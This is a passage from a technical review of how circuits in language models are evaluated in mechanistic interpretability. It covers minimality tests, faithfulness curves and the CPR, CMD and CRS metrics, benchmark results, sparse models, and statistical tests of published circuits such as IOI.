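The test doesn't take an absolute value, so heads that hurt performance can't pass. The procedure picks the conditions most favourable to v, the head being tested, and 18 of the 90 heads still failed, which is a good reason to drop them. The other 72 may have passed only narrowly. F is the accuracy on 500 examples, so if the circuit gets 100 right without K and v, one more right answer with v restored is enough to keep v.

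Other researchers leave K empty. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which looks for circuits in a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, tests each component by removing it alone from the circuit. This takes away the freedom to choose K, but it would reject both halves of the two-circuit model. The paper also compares the result with the full model rather than the intact circuit. Suppose the model scores 0.95, the circuit scores 0.91, and the required drop is 0.05. A component whose removal lowers the circuit's score from 0.91 to 0.90 then passes, although it accounts for only 0.01 of the drop.

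In larger models, single heads may be the wrong unit for this test. Gao and Gao found no single head that was necessary in the intact model among the main groups of their Qwen3-4B circuit. Removing the most important "reader", a head that looks up the matching label, reduces performance by only 0.09 nats. Removing all the readers together reduces it by 0.74 nats, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers changes almost nothing. They explain that no head directly writes more than 0.2 nats, so at least seven heads are needed to produce the answer's 1.3 nats.

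Gao and Gao describe this as a departure from a minimal circuit, but that judgment depends heavily on the threshold. The 1% standard that the IOI heads met would be 0.013 nats here, and the strongest reader easily exceeds that with K empty. They haven't tried other choices of K. If the heads' contributions add up, the choice of K would make no difference, since each head would contribute the same amount whatever else was missing.

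However, the reader heads aren't interchangeable. When Gao and Gao removed seventeen of twenty, the margin on prompts with rare words as labels fell by 0.89. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four only reduced the drop to 0.46, and multiplying it by eight made the drop larger. The other seventeen evidently carry information that those three lack, which is a better reason to keep them than any of their individual scores.

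### Constants that cancel

Niels and Iván found a circuit that passes all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria even though two of its nodes are useless. The model adds up the outputs of three nodes. Node A does the task perfectly by itself, and the other two always output −1 and +1, which cancel. Ablated nodes output zero, so ablating only one of the two constant nodes shifts the sum by one and makes the answer wrong.

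| Circuit | F(C) | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| A | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| A, −1 | 0 | no | no | yes |

The first circuit is the full model, so it is faithful and complete by definition. It is also minimal, because removing any one node brings the score down to 0. But A alone passes too. The minimality test misses the useless pair because it removes only one node at a time and compares the circuit just before and after that removal. If a little noise were added to the constants, the larger circuit would still pass, even though A alone would then do the task better.

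The third circuit adds −1 to the complete circuit {A}. The extra node makes the circuit incomplete, although "incomplete" suggests that something is missing, and deleting the node makes it complete again. The circuit also counts as minimal. Removing −1 changes the score because −1 determines the answer, and removing A changes the score once −1 is gone.

Suppose a researcher divides the same model more coarsely and treats the two constants as one node, O, which always outputs 0. The circuit {A, O} performs the same computation as {A, −1, +1}, but it fails the minimality test because removing O changes nothing, whether or not A is present. Splitting a node in two can therefore make a non-minimal circuit minimal, even though a finer division ought to expose more parts that the circuit can do without.

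Niels and Iván also try a finer division, with a separate node Σ that adds the two constants before the output. They argue that Σ has a low minimality score because removing it is like removing both constants. This is true when K is empty, but if K is {−1}, Σ passes on an unbalanced +1, and removing it raises the score from 0 to 1. Σ is also necessary, then, under Wang and colleagues' criterion.

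The example relies on zero ablation. Mean or resample ablation replaces each constant with itself, so removing either one has no effect and only {A} passes. But two nodes with opposite outputs that vary from prompt to prompt would cause the same problem, because averaging one leaves the other's variation uncancelled. This could matter in practice, because Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers often partly cancel each other.

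Edges raise a similar difficulty. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes two ways of running an edge circuit. In an edge-level test, only the circuit's own edges carry clean activations. In a source-level test, all of a node's outgoing edges carry clean activations if at least one of them is in the circuit. Deleting one of several circuit edges from the same node therefore changes nothing in a source-level test, so each of them looks useless when K is empty. If K contains the node's other circuit edges, deleting the last one stops all of the node's outgoing edges from carrying clean activations, so an unnecessary edge passes if its node is important.

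Niels and Iván recommend computing the minimality score of every group of nodes instead of every single node. This works on both toy models if K can still be any set of the remaining nodes. The cancelling constants fail as a pair, and C₁ passes as a group once C₂ is removed. But real circuits have too many combinations to check. In the IOI circuit, each of the 26 heads could be in the group, in K or in neither, which gives about 2.5 trillion combinations.

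### Three meanings of "minimal"

A researcher who calls a circuit minimal may mean that no single part can go, that no group of parts can go, or that no smaller circuit exists anywhere in the model. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define these levels formally and illustrate them with a model of six nodes. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. The model combines its nodes with XOR (written ⊕), under which any value combined with itself cancels to 0. The nodes are

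v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

and the output is always x₂. All the circuits in the next table produce this output.

| Circuit | No single node can go | No group can go | No smaller circuit exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | true | false: v₂ and v₃ can go together | false |
| v₂, v₄ | true | true | false: v₁ is enough |
| v₁ | true | true | true |

The second row is the easiest to overlook. Someone could test every subset of {v₂, v₄}, find nothing to remove, and never learn that a single node outside the circuit performs the same function as the pair.

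Wang and colleagues' criterion guarantees none of the three if the circuit only has to stay faithful. The combined circuit C₁ ∪ C₂ passes it, although half of its nodes can be removed without losing faithfulness. No node can be removed if the circuit must also stay complete, because removing one from C₁ leaves a circuit that fails without C₂, while the full model without C₂ still works. Researchers who claim that a circuit is minimal therefore have to specify which tests the reduced circuit must still pass, and the definitions from Hadad and colleagues leave this choice to them.

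All 26 heads in the IOI circuit pass the minimality test, but the 13 that the naive circuit leaves out can all be removed if the remaining circuit only has to be faithful.

Some researchers use "minimality" to mean how small a circuit is. Rai and colleagues note that minimality is also called sparsity, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* defines it as the circuit's share of the model's edges. This share doesn't show whether every edge is needed. A random selection of 325 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges has the same 1% share as the best circuit of that size.

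Testing every subset of a circuit is possible only if the circuit is tiny. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, made such circuits by changing the models. The method repeatedly removes the weakest edges and trains a small add-on to the weights so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output. It produced 19 circuits with at most 13 edges, few enough to test every subset. A subset counted as faithful if its accuracy stayed within five percentage points of the full model's.

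Eleven of the 19 circuits had no smaller faithful subset. Seven had one to three unnecessary edges, and the worst had 12 edges when 3 were enough. Senthil Kumar found circuits of similar accuracy in the unmodified models, with a median of 416 edges. The smallest of these had 68 edges, which gives about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets.

Those eleven results show that no group of edges can be removed from the circuit, at least in the retrained models. They cover only subsets of the circuit that the method found, so a smaller circuit could still exist. Even in GPT-2 small, which has 2,041 edges when drawn this way, ruling out every three-edge circuit would take 1.4 billion tests.

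## Trading circuit size against faithfulness

A search method could reach 100% faithfulness on any task by returning the full model, which explains nothing, while an empty circuit is as small as possible but recovers none of the behaviour. A recovery score therefore means little without the circuit's size. Even when sizes are known, comparing only one circuit from each method can mislead. If one method recovers 80% of the behaviour with 100 edges and another recovers 90% with 300, the second may be better at finding important edges, or it may just have kept more of them. To find out, researchers have to score circuits of several sizes from each method.

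### Faithfulness curves

EAP and similar methods give each edge an importance score. A researcher can rank the edges by this score, keep the top 0.1%, then the top 0.2% and so on, and plot each circuit's recovery score against its size. This faithfulness curve always ends at 1, since a circuit with every edge is the full model, but it can go above 1 for smaller circuits.

In ACDC, a higher threshold for keeping an edge gives a smaller circuit. Because ACDC doesn't rank edges, the researcher has to repeat the whole search at several thresholds to plot faithfulness against circuit size. Methods that learn a mask usually need a new training run for each size too.

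Circuits from a ranking are nested, so each one contains all the smaller ones. In practice this restriction seems mild, though it would be a handicap if the best circuit of 50 edges shared little with the best circuit of 500. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, trained two mask-learning methods separately at different sizes. On average, 97% of the components in a smaller circuit also appeared in the larger one for one method, and 90% for the other.

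### CPR and CMD

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define the two areas that now commonly summarise such a curve:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1, where Cₖ is a circuit with a proportion k of the model's edges and f is the circuit's recovery score with a baseline subtracted. Higher is better for CPR, and lower is better for CMD. The benchmark measures f at ten sizes (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the edges) and approximates the integrals from those points.

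Here are two invented methods, with five sizes to keep the arithmetic short:

| | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Method B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.68 |

Between 20% and 50%, for example, method A's faithfulness averages 0.95 over a width of 0.3, which adds 0.285 to its CPR. Method B has a much higher CPR because its circuits produce up to twice the full model's logit difference. This can happen when circuits leave out components that push against the right answer. CMD counts the excess over the full model's logit difference as an error, so method A scores much better on CMD.

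Neither area gives much weight to circuits small enough for a person to study. The range from 50% to 100% of the edges is half of the total width, and the range below 1% is less than a hundredth. Arora and colleagues point out that even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25. The random ranking's curve stays near 0 until half of the edges are included, then climbs to 1 because the circuit approaches the full model.

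### Giving small circuits more weight

The circuit recognition score (CRS), from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale instead:

CRS = Σ wⱼ · min(1, f(Cⱼ)) / Σ wⱼ

The weight wⱼ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on the logarithmic scale. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% of the components therefore counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. With the benchmark's ten sizes, the four circuits of 1% or less get 39% of the weight in CRS, compared with 1.4% in CPR.

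CRS caps each score at 1, so it neither rewards nor penalizes overshooting. In the invented example, method A gets 0.75 and method B gets 0.70, and the difference comes entirely from the smallest circuit. If method B also scored 0.5 at that size, it would beat method A by 0.81 to 0.75, even though its larger circuits double the model's preference for the right answer.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a real case in which CRS disagrees with both of the other measures when comparing two rankings of components for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One ranking recovers much of the behaviour with the smallest circuits, while the other recovers nothing until the circuit contains about 1% of the components, and then overshoots.

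| Curve | CPR | CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises early | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Rises late, then overshoots | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

CMD scores the late curve only slightly better than the other. The CRS result is clearly the right one for someone who wants a circuit of a few heads, because the late ranking is useless at that size.

CRS is partly arbitrary, though, because a logarithmic scale has no natural starting point and the researcher has to choose the smallest circuit size. Adding circuits of 0.01% and 0.02% would give tiny circuits still more weight and lower the score of every method that needs more components than that.

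### Which methods lead

Mueller and colleagues tested search methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the ARC set of school science questions. EAP-IG did best on average on both CPR and CMD. These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder ARC questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
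|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow |
| Attribution patching on whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Exact patching does badly on Qwen, which is surprising because EAP and EAP-IG only estimate the effects that it measures. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow, and because the effect of removing one edge may poorly predict the effect of removing thousands together.

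The choice of ablation during the search also affects the score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP's CMD worsened from 0.03 to 0.29 when it used mean activations instead of activations from altered prompts. The benchmark also uses altered prompts to test the circuits, so this result doesn't show that they are better in general.

The benchmark includes one check that doesn't depend on faithfulness, an InterpBench-style model that performs IOI with a known circuit. The score is the probability that a true edge ranks above an edge from outside the circuit, so guessing would score 0.5. EAP-IG scored 0.71, a slower variant that averages gradients over each layer's activations in turn scored 0.81, and exact patching scored 0.28. The method with the best average on trained models is therefore not the best at finding a known circuit, though one small model is weak evidence for ranking methods.

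Three teams submitted eight methods to the 2025 competition on this benchmark. There was little room to improve CMD on the most-studied task, IOI in GPT-2 small, where the best entries got 0.02, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues report larger gains on CPR, which has no upper limit. Progress on one model also didn't always carry over to another. For the same task, a method that scores whole paths from input to output got a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen. Two of the three teams submitted results for only three combinations of model and task.

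### Training for every size at once

Matryoshka Attribution, which has since taken first place on the benchmark's public leaderboard, learns one score s for each component. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a budget k at random, anywhere from one component to all but one.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1, α = σ(s + c), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Choose the constant c so that the weights add up to k.
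3. Run the model with each component's output set to α times the value it computes plus (1 − α) times its value on an altered prompt.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the logit difference goes up.

A larger budget raises every weight without changing their order, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones and one run covers all sizes. Arora and colleagues estimate that training ordinary masks at enough sizes to draw a curve takes about 50 times as much compute.

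Its average CPR on the leaderboard is 5.6, and the runner-up's is 1.95. On the validation data for IOI in GPT-2 small, the edge version reaches 10.59, compared with 2.02 for EAP-IG and 3.17 for Edge Pruning.

A CPR of 10.59 is hard to reconcile with the usual idea of a faithful circuit. The last point on the curve is the full model, which scores 1 and has a quarter of the weight, so the other nine circuits must average almost 14 times the full model's score. CMD is always at least CPR minus 1, so here it is at least 9.6. Random edges get 0.75, which means they match the full model far more closely than these circuits do.

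This is mostly a consequence of the training objective. Arora and colleagues trained for the largest possible logit difference and achieved it. The same procedure works with other objectives, so a researcher could penalise distance from the full model instead. The leaderboard result doesn't show how well that would work.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR rewards overshooting and neglects small circuits, and they propose a second measure, compactness. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the altered prompt's answer, averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale. With whole nodes as components, the average results on the validation data were:

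| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |

Once a circuit ranks the answers correctly, a larger logit difference doesn't improve its compactness score, and the lead almost disappears. But like any accuracy score, compactness doesn't show when a circuit overshoots, and it doesn't improve when a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes.

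### Circuits of single neurons

The 200-neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B come from an earlier study with the same first author. There, Arora and colleagues also compared several ways of dividing the model into parts and found that the circuit's size depended heavily on which one they used.

In this model, each MLP layer computes 14,336 neurons, then multiplies them by one matrix to produce an output of 4,096 numbers. Earlier work often treated those output numbers as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of the true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the output numbers.

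One proposed explanation is that the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages distinct functions to form in distinct neurons during training. This pressure doesn't apply to the MLP's output coordinates, so a function that occupies one neuron can be spread over thousands of those coordinates.

Neurons also compare well with SAE features, which researchers train to be sparse. When integrated gradients was the search method, the feature circuits were somewhat smaller. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers when it calculates gradients. So part of the apparent advantage of SAE features came from the search method. But RelP did worse than integrated gradients in the node-level tests in *Matryoshka attribution*, with an average CPR of 0.72 compared with 1.30.

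Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so the figure of 200 makes the circuit look larger than a count of distinct neurons would. But the complement consists of the other MLP neurons, so the attention heads apparently keep running and don't count towards the circuit's size.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model that is more likely to contain small circuits, rather than search harder for them in an ordinary model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, describes models trained on Python code in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each training step, the procedure sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

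The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss on each of 20 simple coding tasks. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one with ordinary weights) that predicts code equally well. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the models depend on them.

The neatest example is a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges that decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP layer computes two signals from the opening mark, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

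*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* estimates that training and running a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model with similar capability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the approach to produce a frontier model. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations, so that changing a signal in the sparse model causes a related change in the dense one.

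Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the activations instead of the weights. Their five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer, but only eight can be active at each token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. A circuit of 11 neurons keeps 95% of that probability when all other neurons are set to zero. When only those 11 are removed, the model keeps 20%. In 14 of 15 further examples, the circuit reached 95% within 50 neurons. The median was 12 neurons.

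These numbers are less impressive than they look beside the total of 40,960 neurons, because the search starts from a much smaller pool. Each of the five layers has eight active neurons per token, so a prompt of about ten tokens can involve at most around 400 neurons. Each circuit also explains one prediction on one prompt, while the OpenAI circuits and the 200-neuron circuits in Llama have to work on a whole set of prompts.

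Korznikov and colleagues also measured how much capability a model loses when it is made sparse. Their sparse model predicts text about as well as a dense one with an eighth as many MLP neurons, but its neurons are much easier to describe. They had a language model write a description of each of 100 neurons and use it to guess which new texts would activate the neuron. The guesses were 87% accurate for the sparse model and 61% for the dense model with the same loss (chance is 50%). From the 35 models they trained, they estimate that a model with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. They see this as a path towards larger interpretable models, but they are extrapolating from tiny ones that write children's stories.

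### What counts as one part

A small circuit is useful because a person can hope to understand it, but the number of parts depends on what a researcher calls a part. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small shows how far apart the answers can be:

| Unit | Size of the IOI circuit | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 26 | 18% |
| Heads, counted separately at each token position | – | 1.1% |
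| Edges leaving those heads | 3,641 | 11% |
| Weights inside those heads | about 5.1 million | about 4% |

(None of the rows includes the MLP layers.)

The third row follows Mueller and colleagues' rule for comparing node circuits with edge circuits. Including a node counts as including all of its outgoing edges, and including a fraction of a node's dimensions counts as including that fraction of its edges. This puts both kinds of circuit on one scale, but it makes early components count as very large. A head in layer 0 of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, while a head in layer 11 has only two. Head 0.1 would take up 1.3% of the model by itself, so no node circuit within the 1% limit could include it. Mueller and colleagues think the large size assigned to early components is probably why node circuits do so badly on their benchmark. *Matryoshka attribution* instead measures a node circuit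 by its share of the nodes, so any single head fits within 1%.

Edges also vary in complexity. In GPT-2 small, an edge between two heads passes a vector with hundreds of dimensions, and working out what it carries can take a separate study. In the weight-sparse models, an edge is one nonzero weight, so the nine edges of the quotation-mark circuit are nine numbers, while each head of the IOI circuit contains almost 200,000. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. The number of edges in a weight-sparse circuit is therefore close to the number of things a person has to understand.

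Unlike a circuit of neurons, a circuit of 100 SAE features depends on the SAE's dictionary to define what each feature means, so the feature count understates the length of the full description. The SAE's reconstruction error may also have to be included as an extra node that nobody can interpret.

Counts are most informative when the units stay the same, as in the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models. Even then, a smaller circuit may not be easier to understand, and a published circuit may contain unnecessary edges. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls size only a proxy for interpretability. Its drawing of a circuit that counts nested brackets has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the accompanying text mentions 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the drawing leaves out.

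The researchers nevertheless understood that circuit well enough to predict a failure. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text, so the signal should fade as a list gets longer. When they gave the complete model long nested lists, it closed them with one bracket instead of two, as predicted. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake.

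## Statistical tests of circuit claims

Removing any one of the weakest heads in the IOI circuit changes its logit difference by only 0.04, which is hard to interpret without knowing the effect of removing a useless component. Similarly, the gap of 0.46 between the circuit and the model needs to be compared with the gap for a random circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns such comparisons into five statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits.

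Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researcher assumes to be true and then tries to refute. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the actual data if the null hypothesis is true. Shi and colleagues reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | What rejection means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40–60% of prompts | Distance of the observed share from 50% | Circuit and model are not equally good |
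| Independence | The model's scores without the circuit are unrelated to its normal scores | Strength of the dependence between the two | The complement still has information about the task |
| Minimality | Removing an edge has a larger effect than removing more than 90% of random added edges | Share of random edges with a smaller effect | The edge is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits it beats | The circuit beats more than 90% |
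| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits whose removal does less damage | The circuit matters more than 90% of them |

In the tests for equivalence, independence and minimality, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes unless the data refute it. Too little data therefore makes a circuit more likely to pass. The tests for sufficiency and partial necessity start from the null hypothesis that the circuit is not good, so too little data can make a good circuit fail.

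### Equivalence

If a circuit and the full model are equally good at a task, each should score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher and allows a true rate between 40% and 60%.

None of the four circuits from trained models comes close to outscoring its model on half of the prompts. The IOI circuit outscores GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts, and the other three outscore their models on 3–10%. But the IOI circuit could still pass a test that used too few prompts. With ten prompts, the test rejects equivalence only if the circuit outscores the model at most once or at least nine times, so a circuit with a true rate of 24% would pass 73% of the time. With 100 prompts, it would fail more than 90% of the time.

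Statisticians who want to show that two things are equivalent usually assume that they differ and try to refute that. If circuits were tested this way, a circuit that won exactly half of its comparisons would still need around 70 prompts to pass, and testing on only a few prompts would no longer make passing easier.

The test also ignores the size of the errors, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. A circuit whose logit difference is 5 too high on half of the prompts and 5 too low on the other half would pass easily, while one that is 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail. The test doesn't work for a perfect copy of the model either, because every comparison is a tie. Two of the six circuits, both from models made with the Tracr compiler, have outputs identical to those of the full models. Shi and colleagues count them as equivalent and note that the test can't be applied to them.

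### Independence

The independence test is a strict version of the removal test. If a circuit does all of the work on a task, the model's scores without it should have nothing to do with its normal scores. The test has four steps:

1. Score the intact model on every prompt, and score it again with the circuit ablated.
2. Measure the dependence between the two lists of scores with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect curved relationships as well as straight-line ones.
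3. Shuffle one list many times, so that each score is paired with a score from a random prompt, and recompute the HSIC each time.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher HSIC than the true pairing.

Of the circuits from trained models, only the induction circuit passes. It comes from a two-layer transformer and continues repeated text, for example by adding "ley" to "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". Its p-value is 0.669, but the dataset has only 40 sequences. For comparison, an ordinary correlation test with 40 pairs of scores would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half of the time. The IOI and docstring circuits have the same HSIC as the induction circuit to three decimal places (0.001), yet both fail with a p-value of 0.01. HSIC values from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but it would be rash to conclude that the induction circuit leaves out less information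 than the other two.

A circuit can also pass the independence test when the model can still do the task without it. Suppose the model's logit difference is exactly 3 on every prompt after the circuit is ablated. A constant is independent of everything, so the circuit passes. Reporting the average score after ablation would reveal the problem.

### Minimality

To find out what removing a useless edge looks like, Shi and colleagues add useless edges to the circuit. They draw a random path from the model's input to its output, add it to the circuit, and then remove one of the new edges. The effect of removing an edge e from a circuit C is

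δ(e, C) = average of | f(C, x) − f(C without e, x) |

where f is the task score on prompt x. They repeated this with 10,000 random edges each for IOI and Greater-Than and 1,000 for each of the other circuits. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if its effect is too small to belong in the top tenth of these random effects.

Testing many edges in a circuit raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If 20 edges each had a 5% chance of being wrongly called unnecessary, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such error would be 64%. Shi and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For a circuit of 1,000 edges, a p-value must therefore be below 0.00005 to count as significant. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent.

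The correction is conservative, but it lowers the threshold only slightly here because drawing many random edges takes little compute. With 10,000 random edges, an edge fails the uncorrected test if it beats fewer than about 8,950 of them. Correcting for tests of 1,000 edges lowers that threshold to about 8,880.

The correction does not reduce the opposite error of keeping a useless edge. By definition, a tenth of random edges rank in the top tenth, so if a circuit contained 1,000 useless edges like these, about 100 would look necessary. The test is better at showing that a circuit has some unnecessary edges than at identifying all of them.

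The test also assumes that the random paths are irrelevant. If one runs through an important component outside the circuit, the random effects become larger and the circuit's own edges look less necessary by comparison. Backups also look unnecessary, because the test removes each edge from an otherwise intact circuit. The IOI circuit has eight Backup Name Mover Heads, so its failure is unsurprising.

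Removing many edges together is more informative. Shi and colleagues deleted edges in order of their effect, smallest first, and measured faithfulness as they went. The Greater-Than circuit was just as faithful without around 50% of its edges, and the IOI circuit could lose about 20% with little change. On IOI, faithfulness sometimes improved and sometimes worsened as they deleted edges, which Shi and colleagues attribute to components such as the negative heads.

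### Results for the six circuits

| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | none (identical) | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | none (identical) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
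| Greater-Than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |

The original table uses ticks and crosses. The text clearly treats a tick as a pass, and the appendix says that retaining the null hypothesis counts as passing the independence test. But the table's caption says that a tick means the null hypothesis was rejected. Taken literally, that would make the Tracr circuits fail every test and the IOI circuit pass every test. The caption is the same in the version Shi and colleagues published at NeurIPS.

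The docstring result is less certain. The main text says that this circuit passes the minimality test, but the appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits do, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from random ones. The main text also says that random edges in this small model have almost no effect, so even an edge with a tiny effect could clearly pass the test.

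The Tracr results are a useful but easy check that the tests accept circuits known to be correct. The sequence-reversing model, for example, has only six test inputs, the possible orderings of 1, 2 and 3. Only two of the trained models had circuits that passed any of the tests, and both are toy transformers, one with two layers and the other with four. Shi and colleagues consider the induction circuit the closest to the ideal, but it does worse than the full model on nearly every sequence.

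### Beating random circuits

To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit only has to be closer to the full model than most random circuits are, which is a much weaker requirement than equivalence with the model. Shi and colleagues measure closeness by the average absolute difference between the circuit's score and the model's score on each prompt, so scores that are too high can't cancel scores that are too low. They build each random circuit by adding complete paths from input to output until it has the desired number of edges.

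Each comparison used 100 randomly drawn circuits. Suppose a candidate beats exactly 90% of all possible random circuits, the most the null hypothesis allows. It would have a 5.8% chance of beating at least 95 of the 100 drawn, and a 2.4% chance of beating at least 96. A candidate must therefore beat at least 96 to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

A sample of 100 random circuits is small for such a high standard. A circuit that truly beats 95% of random circuits has only a 44% chance of beating at least 96 in a sample of 100. With 1,000 random circuits, it would pass the test almost every time.

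All four circuits from trained models were convincingly more faithful than random circuits. This held for the docstring and induction circuits when the random circuits had 30% of the model's edges, and for the IOI and Greater-Than circuits even when the random circuits had 90%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits' faithfulness isn't due to chance, which seems right but is a modest conclusion.

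Random circuits of the same size are an especially weak baseline. If a researcher includes each of a model's edges independently with probability 1%, the chance of including all of a particular three-edge chain is one in a million. Sampling whole paths makes this baseline slightly stronger because the edges are then connected, but a circuit that is far from faithful can still outperform nearly all the random ones.

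Larger random circuits are harder to beat, but how much harder depends on the size of the candidate. If each edge has a 90% chance of being included, 35% of random circuits will contain all of a 10-edge candidate, but only about one in 38,000 will contain all of a 100-edge candidate. If every edge matters, the larger candidate will therefore beat more of the random circuits. So the 90% for IOI and the 30% for induction don't mean that the IOI circuit is better.

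To account for this, Shi and colleagues suggest comparing the probability that a random circuit matches the candidate with the probability that it includes the whole candidate. If the candidate contains everything the task needs and nothing else, a random circuit should match it only when it includes all of it, so the two probabilities should be about equal at every size. They were closer for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit, although both circuits had beaten random circuits of similar sizes. Plotting both probabilities takes little extra work and is more informative than passing a single test.

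Random circuits are also at a disadvantage because nobody has selected them for their scores. Suppose someone draws 1,000 random circuits and keeps the one that does best on a set of prompts. On those prompts, it will beat about 99.9% of further random circuits. Part of its lead may be luck, and that part will disappear on new prompts. The test is fair only on prompts that weren't used to find the circuit.

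### Removing random circuits

Partial necessity applies the same idea to removal. For all four circuits, removing the candidate did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from its complement. When the random circuits were drawn from the whole model instead, the docstring circuit failed and the other three passed. This second comparison is harder to pass because a random circuit may include some of the candidate's own edges.

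Surprisingly, on IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the candidate circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement values came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. This may be because damage is measured as distance from the model's normal score. If the intact model scores 3.5 and ablating everything brings the score to 0, the damage is 3.5. If ablating only the circuit leaves components that push towards the wrong name and bring the score to −1, the damage is 4.5. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough on its own to judge it, particularly with altered prompts.

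### Finding the same circuit twice

The five tests evaluate a circuit that has already been found, but a search on a different sample of prompts might have returned another one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from limited data, like the result of an opinion poll, and measures how much it varies.

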